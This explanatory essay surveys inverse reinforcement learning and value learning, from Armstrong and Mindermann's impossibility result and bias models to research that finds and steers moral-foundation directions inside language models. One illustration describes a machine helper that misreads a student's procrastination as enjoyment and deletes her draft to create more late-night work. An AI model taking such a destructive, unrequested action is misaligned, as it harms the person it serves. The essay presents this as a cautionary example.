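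The NIPS reviewer complained that the draft assumed the sensible pair was complex even given the policy, without justifying this, but later found the authors' explanation convincing. There is still a gap in the argument. Showing that the sensible pair is complex isn't enough, because the policy is complex too. Since the pair determines the policy, its complexity is roughly

K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π),

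where the last term is the length of the shortest program that finds the pair when given the policy. The conjecture is that this term is large.

It could be small if Nora's brain really contained something like a set of desires and a flawed procedure for acting on them. The shortest program for her behaviour might then work by computing p(R). In that case, every degenerate pair would contain the sensible pair within its copy of her policy, and would probably be slightly longer than the sensible pair. A preference for simplicity would then rule out the degenerate pairs. The theorem about degenerate pairs is consistent with this, since it shows only that they are within c bits of the simplest pair.

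Physicists could face the same difficulty. They explain events by laws and initial conditions, but someone could always propose a single "law" that outputs everything that ever happens. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Physicists can usually ignore the problem because the strange law makes the same predictions as the ordinary explanation. Nora's friend has to deal with it, because explanations that predict Nora's behaviour equally well lead to different choices of lunch.

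The conjecture is still plausible. Nobody designed the brain as a reward function plus a planner, so its shortest description may have many parts, and people would then have to argue about which parts count as what Nora wants. But the conjecture is the least secure part of the argument. The claim about (p, R) and (−p, −R) is much more secure because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### Does the choice of language matter?

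Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument fails in some languages. For example, someone could invent a language in which the program "0" outputs the sensible pair and every other pair requires an enormously long program. They reply that such a language is not reasonable, but admit that nobody has a general account of what makes a language reasonable. A person could design this language only if she already knew the sensible pair, so she would be building the answer into her prior.

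Ordinary language may be a bit like this. Words such as "want", "temptation" and "regret" make the sensible account of Nora very short, just as "green" describes emeralds more briefly than "grue" does. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judgements of rationality with social skills, which feel simple to people but are very hard to program. Someone who objects that the cake-hater is obviously the more complicated explanation is probably measuring complexity in ordinary language.

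The size of the constant c matters too. The reviewer criticised the draft for giving no upper limit on it, and the published paper only requires that c should seem low enough. A simplicity prior gives a pair with 20 extra bits about a millionth of the weight, so even if c is only 20, the prior could favour the sensible pair over its negative by about a million to one, or favour the negative by the same margin. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the two pairs have comparable complexity, but not that the prior gives them similar weight.

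Yet any such advantage seems to come from arbitrary conventions. The cake-lover may have the shorter description in a language with a built-in command for finding the highest number, and the cake-hater may have it in a language with a command for finding the lowest. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) describes conditions under which a universal computer treats reward and punishment symmetrically. Under those conditions, an agent that responds to reward as another responds to punishment, and vice versa, gets the opposite score on a standard measure of intelligence, and agents that ignore rewards score zero.

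A reader's comment on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, an essay about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, illustrates the convention with a chess program. The program gives winning a high score and looks for the move with the highest score. Reversing the sign of every score and having the program look for the lowest makes it "anti-rational". If this version runs on a computer that stores positive and negative numbers the other way round, the same wires carry the same signals as when the original program runs on an ordinary computer.

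The reader was partly right to conclude that the difference between rational and anti-rational lies in our model of the program and not in the program itself. An engineer who minimises costs uses numbers with the opposite sign from one who maximises profits, but she is not trying to fail. Nora's friend still has to decide whether high numbers mean that something is good or bad for her, though, and simplicity does not settle that.

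### Other kinds of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and some of the degenerate pairs look slow. The greedy planner has to run Nora's policy once for each action she could take to find which one earns the reward in R_π. A measure that penalises slow programs might therefore seem to exclude the cake-lover and the cake-hater.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures, which add either the running time or its logarithm to the length of the program. Neither affects the creature of habit, because its planner takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself. For the other two pairs, they suppose that the planner has access to the program that computes the reward function. It can then detect a reward for doing whatever the policy does, and run the policy. They only sketch the proof, and it depends on this substantive extra assumption.

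Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work either. The creature of habit has the simplest possible reward function, and the other two have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Nora could still be a creature of habit on weekdays and a rational cake-lover at weekends. By choosing how to divide the days, we can put as much of the complexity as we like in either the planner or the reward function.

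Machine-learning researchers usually encourage simplicity through regularisation, which penalises complicated models. In a note introducing Armstrong's earlier version of the argument, Rohin Shah writes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularisation. He still regards it as suggestive evidence that regularisation would fail too.

Readers of Armstrong's post also wondered whether a few obvious constraints would be enough. One said he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than stab himself, and argued that a single example like this is enough to reject the anti-rational explanation. Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular reward function is easy. Saying that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational excludes the degenerate pairs. But he thinks that a vast number of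 other wrong reward functions are also simpler than the right one, and that by the time we have excluded them all we will have specified the right one by hand. This reply is only as certain as the conjecture it depends on. The sandwich example also assumes that the person with the knife did not want to be stabbed, which is reasonable, but his behaviour does not establish it.

### Would more evidence help?

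Real observers see more than one person, and a bias that thousands of people share should be easier to recognise than one person's quirk. If a single flawed planner could explain all their policies, the shortest program for the whole population might well contain it. This makes the conjecture less convincing for populations than for individuals. But Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs apply equally well if we treat the population as one agent. Two minus signs are still enough to redescribe everyone as anti-rational with the opposite values, and this takes no more bits for a million people than for Nora.

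Results about learning from many people avoid this problem by assuming the people have some competence. Rawat and Rust report that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and how much they discount the future, but the observer has to know that they are experts.

Watching people learn raises the same difficulty. If Nora tried both dishes for a month and then settled on cake, most people would conclude that she had learned what she liked. But an anti-rational learner would settle on the dish she hated. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies observers who watch someone improve. It assumes either that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero or that her choices approach those of a noisily rational agent, and finds that some guarantees are impossible even with these assumptions.

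Asking Nora what she wants doesn't settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour and so is already part of her policy. If she says after lunch that she wishes she had taken the salad, she could still be a rational cake-lover who also enjoys saying that she regrets eating cake. Her words help only if we assume that she usually means them and knows what she wants. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that relies on the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many records it has. The paper notes that direct statements of preference can remove the ambiguity if they are reliable, but no amount of ambiguous testimony can show that testimony is reliable.

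Scientists might instead examine Nora's brain. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These motives give her opposite reward functions for this hand. If we could see that she was computing probabilities from the cards and calling when her chance of winning was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. We would learn more this way than from her actions alone, but we would first need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and the chance of winning.

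Sometimes even an agent's full algorithm doesn't determine what the agent values. Armstrong describes a machine that can press either of two buttons. It presses the first until an outsider presses a third button, and then it switches to the second. When the outsider presses the third button again, the machine switches back. The machine may value pressing the first button, and the outsider is overriding that preference. It may value pressing the second, and the outsider is freeing it from a constraint. Or the third button may change what it values. All three descriptions are consistent with complete knowledge of how the machine works.

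A person is much more complicated than this machine, and complexity may narrow the possible interpretations. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses a frog that snaps at small dark objects, including metal balls. The frog may be after flies, food or just dark spots. If it could also smell and hear flies, and left for a better pond when it got too many metal balls, "flies" would be a more plausible answer than "dark spots". Petersen follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a rich enough system has only one interpretation in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. But we narrow the interpretations by assuming that the frog's behaviour generally serves its goals, since an anti-rational frog that hated flies would move to the same pond.

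*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) concludes from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper that anyone inferring rewards must either assume how people turn rewards into behaviour or learn it from examples in which the rewards are already known.

### Is this Hume's problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their no-free-lunch result as an instance of the is–ought problem, David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without a further assumption. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

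This comparison is only partly right. "Nora likes cake" is a statement of fact about Nora, not a claim about what anyone ought to do. Even if her friend knew for certain that it was true, the friend could still ask whether it would be right to serve her cake every day. Hume's problem is how to get from facts like this one to a conclusion about what is right, and a complete solution to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would not solve it.

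The comparison works better for rationality. Calling anchoring a bias implies that people shouldn't let an irrelevant number affect what they pay. Separating what Nora wants from the mistakes she makes therefore requires a standard of good reasoning, which a description of her behaviour doesn't contain.

Armstrong and Mindermann also state the problem in terms of probability. To find out how well a reward function explains a policy, we have to average over the possible planners:

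P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p).

Behaviour alone does not supply P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Stated this way, the problem looks more like Goodman's than Hume's, because several hypotheses fit all the data and the learner needs a prior to choose between them.

It differs from Goodman's problem in that no future lunch will show whether Nora is a cake-lover or a cake-hater, whereas someone who waits until time *t* will see whether new emeralds are green or blue. This raises the question of whether there is a fact to discover. In the discussion of the clickbait example in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, the essay's author maintains that preferences are an interpretation we place on an agent. The reader with the chess program replies that misery is bad in itself, so a learner that understood what misery was like would not need to assume that people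 dislike it, but concedes that this doesn't explain why evolution produced creatures that avoid misery instead of seeking it.

In the clickbait example, programmers want to filter out posts that people click on but don't really want to see. They have to label examples by their own judgement, which usually works because users judge in much the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. The claim that people did not learn these assumptions from observation goes further than the theorem, which is only about observing behaviour. A child also knows what it is like to want cake and be disappointed, but to apply this knowledge to Nora, she has to assume that Nora is like her. This assumption is about minds and need not be moral, since a swindler relies on it as much as a friend does.

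## Which assumptions about people make their values learnable?

Nora's behaviour is compatible with any values, so a friend who wants to give her what she values must assume something about how people's wants lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple normative assumptions will be enough and that the rest can be learned from data. A strong assumption leaves less to learn, but it can badly mislead the friend if Nora doesn't fit it.

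### Perfect rationality

The strongest candidate assumption is that people always choose what is best by their own standards. This rules out an anti-rational cake-hater. If Nora cares about anything, her friend faces only the ambiguities that remain even with perfectly rational agents, such as potential shaping.

A learner that assumes people are perfectly rational must interpret every mistake as something the person wanted. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The learner would have to conclude that she wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it. Inconsistent choices are also a problem. If Nora chooses salad one day in four and cake on the others, the learner must conclude that she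 is indifferent between them.

### Noisy rationality

Most researchers therefore assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. Cao and colleagues used much the same rule. Written out in full, the probability of action *a* in state *s* is

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b)),

where Q(s,a) is again the expected total reward and the sum covers every available action *b*. The number β plays the part of 1/λ, so a higher β means fewer mistakes.

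Suppose β is 1, and Nora's friend thinks that one dish is worth 1 more to her than the other but doesn't know whether it is cake or salad. Nora should then take the dish she values more about 73 per cent of the time. Each cake she takes multiplies the odds that she values cake more by e, or about 2.72, and each salad divides them by e. After 15 cakes and five salads, the evidence favours cake by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

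This is reasonable if Nora's mistakes are random. But if she wants the salad and can't resist the cake once she sees it, she makes the same mistake each time, and every further lunch makes her friend more confident, wrongly, that she prefers cake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) makes the same point about a person who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

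### Biases with names

Evans and colleagues instead built particular weaknesses into their model. One was hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. This explains why someone might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

Suppose cake gives Nora 4 as soon as she eats it, salad gives her 6 one step later, and *k* is 1. At the counter, cake is worth 4 to her and salad 6/2 = 3. Three steps earlier, cake was worth 4/4 = 1 and salad 6/5 = 1.2. So she sets out for the salad but chooses the cake when she reaches the counter. Evans and colleagues call such a person naive if she doesn't foresee her change of mind, and sophisticated if she does. A sophisticated Nora might take a longer route to avoid the cake counter.

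A detour allows an observer to tell temptation from preference. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, but takes a long route to the café that avoids a doughnut shop. A model that allows only random mistakes infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The model with hyperbolic discounting gave a 59 per cent probability that they prefer the café, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have had no reason to take the detour. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to half to show much. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen someone choose the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation of both a lapse and a detour.

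Evans and colleagues judge their model by whether its conclusions match people's, and they say that finding another standard is a priority. The model also treats hyperbolic discounting as a bias, so what Nora wants in the morning counts as her real preference and what she wants at the counter counts as a lapse. But someone else could say that her values change as she gets closer to the cake.

If a learner knows a person's bias, that person's behaviour can even reveal more about their values than a rational person's would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person always moves away from a dangerous hole, whatever she values, so an observer learns nothing from her choice. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so the observer learns which one that is. Uncertainty can also help. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference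 Learning* (2021) studies people who must choose between two options without knowing the facts, and proves that harder decisions make their preferences easier to identify, even if they don't decide optimally. For instance, a judge who thinks that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if she is more than 90 per cent sure. An observer can't learn this ratio from clear cases, because judges with very different ratios would decide them the same way.

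All this depends on choosing the right bias. Shah and colleagues note that an observer who wrongly attributes the late paper to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help her could then make more of that work for her, for example by deleting her draft.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases instead of having a researcher list them. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving through mazes with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some planned perfectly, some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation or took detours to avoid it, and some were over- or underconfident. Half of the 12 kinds also made random mistakes. A neural network learned to imitate how each kind of person planned. The researchers then worked backwards through the network to find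 the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour.

The researchers first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes. That alone did not rule out anti-rational people, so they added one of two other assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes and had it infer the rest. In the other, they gave it none of the rewards, but first trained its network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to the data. The table gives the average share of the best possible reward that someone would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

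| Assumption about the simulated people | Share of best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Same planner in every maze, many rewards known | 89.5% |
| Same planner in every maze, nearly rational | 86.4% |
| Same planner in every maze, nothing else | 2.6% |

The last row is an ablation of the kind Warstadt and Bowman describe. Without the assumption that people are roughly rational, the program failed almost completely at inferring values, but it predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, this version predicted 72 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for the other four. A learner therefore doesn't need this assumption if it only has to predict what people will do.

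Shah and colleagues were disappointed overall because the network planned imprecisely. For perfectly rational people, an exact planning method recovered 98 per cent of the possible reward, while the two learning methods recovered about 87 per cent. They concluded that the loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning biases, but their figures support this only for people who make no random mistakes. Averaged over all 12 kinds of people, the exact method recovered 72 per cent, because it recovered less than 9 per cent for two of the noisy kinds.

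The simulated people were also unrealistically consistent. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people may use different shortcuts when they shop than when they choose a career. The version with known rewards also needs someone to supply those rewards, and that person must judge what people want in at least some situations.

### Believing people about their mistakes

An observer could also rely on people to point out their own mistakes. If the smoker says he wishes he didn't smoke, the observer can count his smoking as a failure of his planner rather than as something he values. As with Nora's regrets about lunch, this works only if people usually mean what they say, but it requires no theory of bias.

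However, people can't report mistakes they don't notice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, and one person's sincere answers can conflict. Influence is a more serious problem. An advertiser could manipulate someone into buying a product and then take the purchase as proof that she wanted it, and she might even agree. So the observer needs another normative assumption, about which statements to trust and under what conditions.

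Other people's opinions may help a learner, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann propose using this agreement to find the assumptions that people share. This agreement would serve a similar purpose to the mazes with known rewards, though a learner would also pick up any mistakes that everybody makes.

### When the assumption is slightly wrong

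Small errors in the assumed planner can cause large errors in the inferred values. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if an observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what the person's actions lead to, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, a distance they consider very large.

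This is because potential shaping cancels out only for one exact discount factor. Suppose Martin's γ is 0.9, television is worth 1 to him and going to the casino is worth nothing. An observer who thinks his γ is 0.91 could conclude that the casino gives him a reward of 910 at once and −1,000 one step later, because 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. These rewards explain his behaviour perfectly. But someone who uses them with the correct γ to plan Martin's evening will calculate that the casino is worth 910 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 10, and send him there.

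An error in β is harmless by the same measure, because it changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not how they rank policies.

These results describe the worst case and don't show that a typical small error leads to disaster. An observer who could rule out rewards as enormous as Martin's casino winnings would avoid this particular mistake. Skalse and Abate suggest this kind of restriction on the possible reward functions, but note that the true one must remain among them. Experimental results are less alarming. Chan and colleagues, whose work Skalse and Abate summarise in their longer paper, found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors, but the errors shrink as the model improves. In the maze experiment, the exact method wrongly assumed perfect rationality and still recovered 96 to 99 per cent of the possible reward for four of the five kinds of biased people who made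 no random mistakes. Shah and colleagues suspect this happened because most of these people eventually reached the best square anyway, which would make the mazes an easy test.

### Do people compare outcomes or decisions?

A learner that infers values from people's comparisons must also assume what people are comparing. The usual assumption is that they prefer whichever behaviour collects more reward while they watch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate a problem with this assumption using two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no damage, so the usual assumption implies that people will prefer it.

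Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which here means how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward anyone could still earn from that point. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts safe, loses nothing and ends with a crash it can't avoid, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second starts where a scrape is the best it can hope for, and gets exactly that, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. People who compare regret should prefer the second clip.

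To test this, they taught people a delivery game in which a van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. They then collected 1,812 comparisons of short clips from 50 people. The regret model assigned people's answers a typical probability of about 57 per cent (a loss of 0.57), compared with 54 per cent for the usual model (0.62) and 50 per cent for guessing (0.69). Neither model predicted individual answers well, but when the researchers used fewer than about 100 comparisons to infer the rewards, the regret model led to a nearly perfect driver more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the researchers had chosen some of the clips specifically to help the usual model.

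The two models can also disagree no matter how much data there is. The van should hurry to its destination if every step has a reward of −1, but drive around forever if every step has a reward of +1. When people compare clips of equal length by the rewards in them, their answers are the same in both cases, so the answers can't show whether the van should ever arrive. Knox and colleagues proved that comparisons based on regret determine which policies are best.

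The choice between these models resembles a moral disagreement about whether to judge people by their decisions or by the outcomes. A drunk driver who gets home safely has done no harm but made a terrible decision. A learner will misread people's judgments of him if it assumes they are judging the outcome when they are judging the decision, or the reverse. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is doubtful outside simple games.

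### What infants expect

People interpret each other constantly, so they must rely on some assumption of this kind. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra have argued that infants expect agents to pursue their goals efficiently. In an experiment from the 1990s, they and their colleagues showed twelve-month-olds a circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. After the barrier was removed, infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it took a straight path, which suggests that the pointless jump surprised them.

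Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants can also infer how much a character values a target from the effort it will make to reach it. In their cartoons, a character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one, and jumped a medium barrier to reach another target but refused a high one. If the barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and the character acts only when the reward exceeds the effort, then the first target is worth between 1 and 2 and the second between 2 and 3. The infants then saw both targets equally far from the character, with no barriers. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and with gaps in the ground, to make sure that infants were not just responding to height or distance.

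| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time if the character chose the less valued target | If it chose the more valued target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

In all three experiments, infants looked longer when the character chose the target it had worked less hard for. The samples were small, as they were in the first study of helpers and hinderers. But the researchers made their predictions for the second and third experiments in advance, and both predictions were correct. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants are born with this way of understanding action or learn it by watching others and moving their own bodies.

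Looking times measure only what infants predict, though. An infant who thought the character hated the second target and always acted against its own interests would make the same prediction. To find out whether infants think the character *likes* that target, researchers would have to let them do something for the character, such as hand it one of the two targets.

### From a relative's choices to a moral theory

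*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses the same kind of inference to explain how children learn whose interests count. In its model, a person's utility can include other people's utilities, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose a girl sees her aunt give up an afternoon to help the aunt's brother. The aunt's own utility falls by 2 and her brother's rises by 6. The aunt won't make the same sacrifice for a stranger, even when he would gain 10. If she is rational, she gives her brother a weight of more than 2/6, or a third, and the stranger a weight of less than 2/10, or a fifth.

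The girl would learn little by working out such weights one person at a time. In the model, she assumes that the weights come from a few abstract principles, such as favouring relatives or members of one's group, and infers how much each principle matters to the people around her. She can then predict how her aunt would treat a cousin neither of them has met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call a weighted set of such principles a moral theory, though they acknowledge that it is only one part of morality. Such a theory leaves out, for example, the difference between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect.

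Knowing her aunt's moral theory doesn't commit the girl to it. In the model, she has two motives for adopting values. She wants to share the values of people she cares about, which by itself would only average the values already in a community. She also wants her principles to fit her own attachments. If she has learned to care little about outsiders but then becomes fond of one, she may give more weight to outsiders in general. This offers an answer to May's objection that learners who only infer existing rules could never improve on them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also mention the rapid change in attitudes to same-sex marriage.

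| Part of the model | Given or learned | Needed to infer other people's values? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities that can include other people's utilities | Given | Yes |
| Principles for valuing people, such as favouring relatives | Given | Yes |
| A method for inferring weights from actions | Given | Yes |
| The weight others give each principle | Learned | This is the result |
| Some concern for other people's welfare | Given | No |
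| Two motives for adopting values | Given | No |
| The learner's own weights | Learned | No |

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues regard some concern for others as part of a universal human core that children don't have to infer. Their model shows how a learner with all this structure could acquire a moral theory from a few observations. It doesn't establish that children are born with the structure, or that a learner with less would fail.

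### A prior about minds

The assumption that people are roughly rational is a prior about minds. It connects what people want with what they do, and it applies equally to a chess opponent and a friend.

Armstrong and Mindermann still have good reason to call the assumption normative. Deciding that Nora's morning plan counts for more than her choice at the counter, or that the smoker's regret counts for more than his cigarettes, requires a view about what is good for a person. But a view about what is good for someone doesn't imply that anyone else has a duty to promote that good.

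The concern for others that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build into their learner is the clearest candidate for a moral prior in any of these models. A girl without it could still work out exactly how much her aunt cares about her brother and about strangers, but she wouldn't care about them herself.

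## What do language models learn about morality from predicting text?

Pretraining repeatedly adjusts a language model so that it gives more probability to the word that actually comes next in a passage of text. The model never sees an aunt give up her afternoon for her brother, and nobody asks it whether anything is wrong. But people often write down moral verdicts, in novels, advice columns and online arguments, and knowing what people condemn helps to predict what they write. Someone who begins a sentence with "My brother read my diary and I feel" is more likely to continue with "betrayed" than with "lucky". Ordinary text therefore contains something like the teacher's labels for the sixteen acts, mixed in with text that has nothing to do with morality.

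Early research mostly measured models' moral verdicts. In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported that BERT, an early language model from Google, represented actions in a way that roughly matched people's views of what one should and shouldn't do. ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, has more than 130,000 short scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers. Delphi predicted such judgements better than standard language models did, but because it was trained on moral labels, its success doesn't show what a model learns about morality from ordinary text.

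### Five kinds of moral concern

Much recent work uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. According to the theory, people's moral judgements draw on several partly separate concerns. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberty was added later. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gives examples from a survey in which people rate how wrong various acts are.

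| Concern | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Care | A teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness | A student copies a classmate's answers in an exam |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
| Authority | A girl takes the car after her curfew, against her father's orders |
| Sanctity | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it |
| None (social norm only) | Someone refuses to replace an old rotary phone |

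The theory also classifies care and fairness as "individualizing" concerns, which protect individuals, and the other three as "binding" concerns, which hold groups together.

Kirgis gave the survey to 21 fine-tuned models and found that their ratings differed from those of Americans, but could not tell whether pretraining or fine-tuning caused the differences. To separate the two, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their fine-tuned versions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examining the models' internal activity as well as their answers.

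### From labelled stories to a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text so far as a list of numbers, usually several thousand, which we can treat as a point in space. If the model distinguishes stories about cruelty from stories about bad manners, their points should tend to lie in different parts of that space.

Yu and colleagues started with the published survey items, had another language model write more in the same style, and asked human experts to check them. This gave them just over 200 one-sentence stories for each of the five original concerns and as many about breaches of social norms. They fed the stories to each model and recorded its list of numbers at the last word. They found the direction for care at a given layer by averaging the lists for the care stories, subtracting the average for the contrasting stories, and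 scaling the result to a length of 1.

Suppose a model represented each text with only two numbers. If the care stories averaged (5, 2) and the stories about social norms averaged (2, −2), the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, would give the direction (0.6, 0.8). To score a new text, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results. A text at (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 and a text at (1, 1) scores 1.4, so the first lies further in the direction of care.

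The new texts were Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral concern. The models saw the posts without the labels. This is a fair test of whether a direction captures something general, because a rambling Reddit post is very different from a one-sentence story about someone on a subway.

Yu and colleagues compared the scores of two groups of posts using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far we would have to move one group's scores, on average, to make their distribution match the other's. They divided this distance by the typical spread of scores within a group. The direction separated the posts in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five concerns, by distances of 0.16 to 0.71. The base models had therefore picked up something about each concern before any fine-tuning.

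### How good are the directions?

The separation is weak, however. Another measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen post with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post. Chance would give 0.5. For the 35 cases as a group, Yu and colleagues report only that every AUC exceeded 0.55. The median across the seven models was highest for authority, at 0.61, and lowest for loyalty, at 0.56.

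Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the directions separate the posts, because they come from the best-performing layer among those where the direction pointed the right way. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the directions pointed the wrong way at a third of the layers on average. The paper also describes the comparison posts inconsistently, in one place as all posts without the given label and in another as a social-norm baseline. If the comparison posts had no moral content, a direction that detected moral talk of any kind would have passed the test.

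The result also depends on human labels. A space with thousands of dimensions has directions for formality, the weather and many other things, and researchers can find the one for care only because someone has already sorted the stories. The result shows that people who have the concept can recover it from the model's activity, but not that the model itself uses care as a category.

It also doesn't show that the direction is about right and wrong. Yu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the models' activity down into narrower features. GPT-5.1 then described the texts that activated each feature, and people checked the descriptions. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the features closest to the care direction included one for babies and childcare and one for health information. Those closest to the authority direction included one for formal institutions such as governments.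 The directions therefore partly track a text's topic, and a text can be about childcare or government without involving right or wrong.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models separate morality into several irreducible dimensions, as moral foundations theory does, but their comparisons between moral concerns support this only in part. Loyalty and authority almost merged in all 14 models, with distances of only 0.06 to 0.27 between them. In 12 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, whereas the theory groups fairness with care and puts authority in a second group. The paper also cites evidence that the relations between these concerns vary across cultures, so the theory's grouping may not be universal among people either.

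Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the cosine similarity between directions for six moral concerns, including liberty, in OLMo-2 1B, a small base model. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The six moral directions averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions, such as past versus present tense. The moral concerns are therefore distinct in the model but share something that the other distinctions lack. This could be moral relevance, but Reblitz-Richardson did not rule out emotional charge. There was no sign of the theory's two groups, but with only six concerns the test could not have reached statistical significance even if the groups had been perfectly distinct.

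### Pushing a model along a direction

Researchers might find a direction that has no effect on what the model does. To test whether their directions had an effect, Yu and colleagues gave the models a moral questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. While a model processed each question, they changed its activity at one layer by adding or subtracting a multiple of one direction. The largest change was a fifth of the activity's usual size. In 68 of 70 cases (five concerns in each of 14 models), the model's score for the corresponding concern rose or fell roughly in proportion to the change.

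The directions therefore have a causal effect on the answers, though the effect is tiny in some base models. The base version of Mistral-7B had a slope of 0.13, so the largest push, 0.2, would change its average answer by about 0.03 points. The fine-tuned version had a slope of 2.62, so the same push would change its average answer by about half a point. Llama-3.1-8B also became easier to steer after fine-tuning, but in all four pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models, the base version was two to four times as easy to steer as the fine-tuned one.

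Fine-tuning changed the directions themselves in equally varied ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance for care grew by 0.35, and the share of layers where directions pointed the wrong way fell from 33 to 4 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the distances for all five concerns shrank, by 0.09 to 0.34. The base models had already learned to make these distinctions, and fine-tuning only made them stronger or weaker.

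### When the distinctions appear

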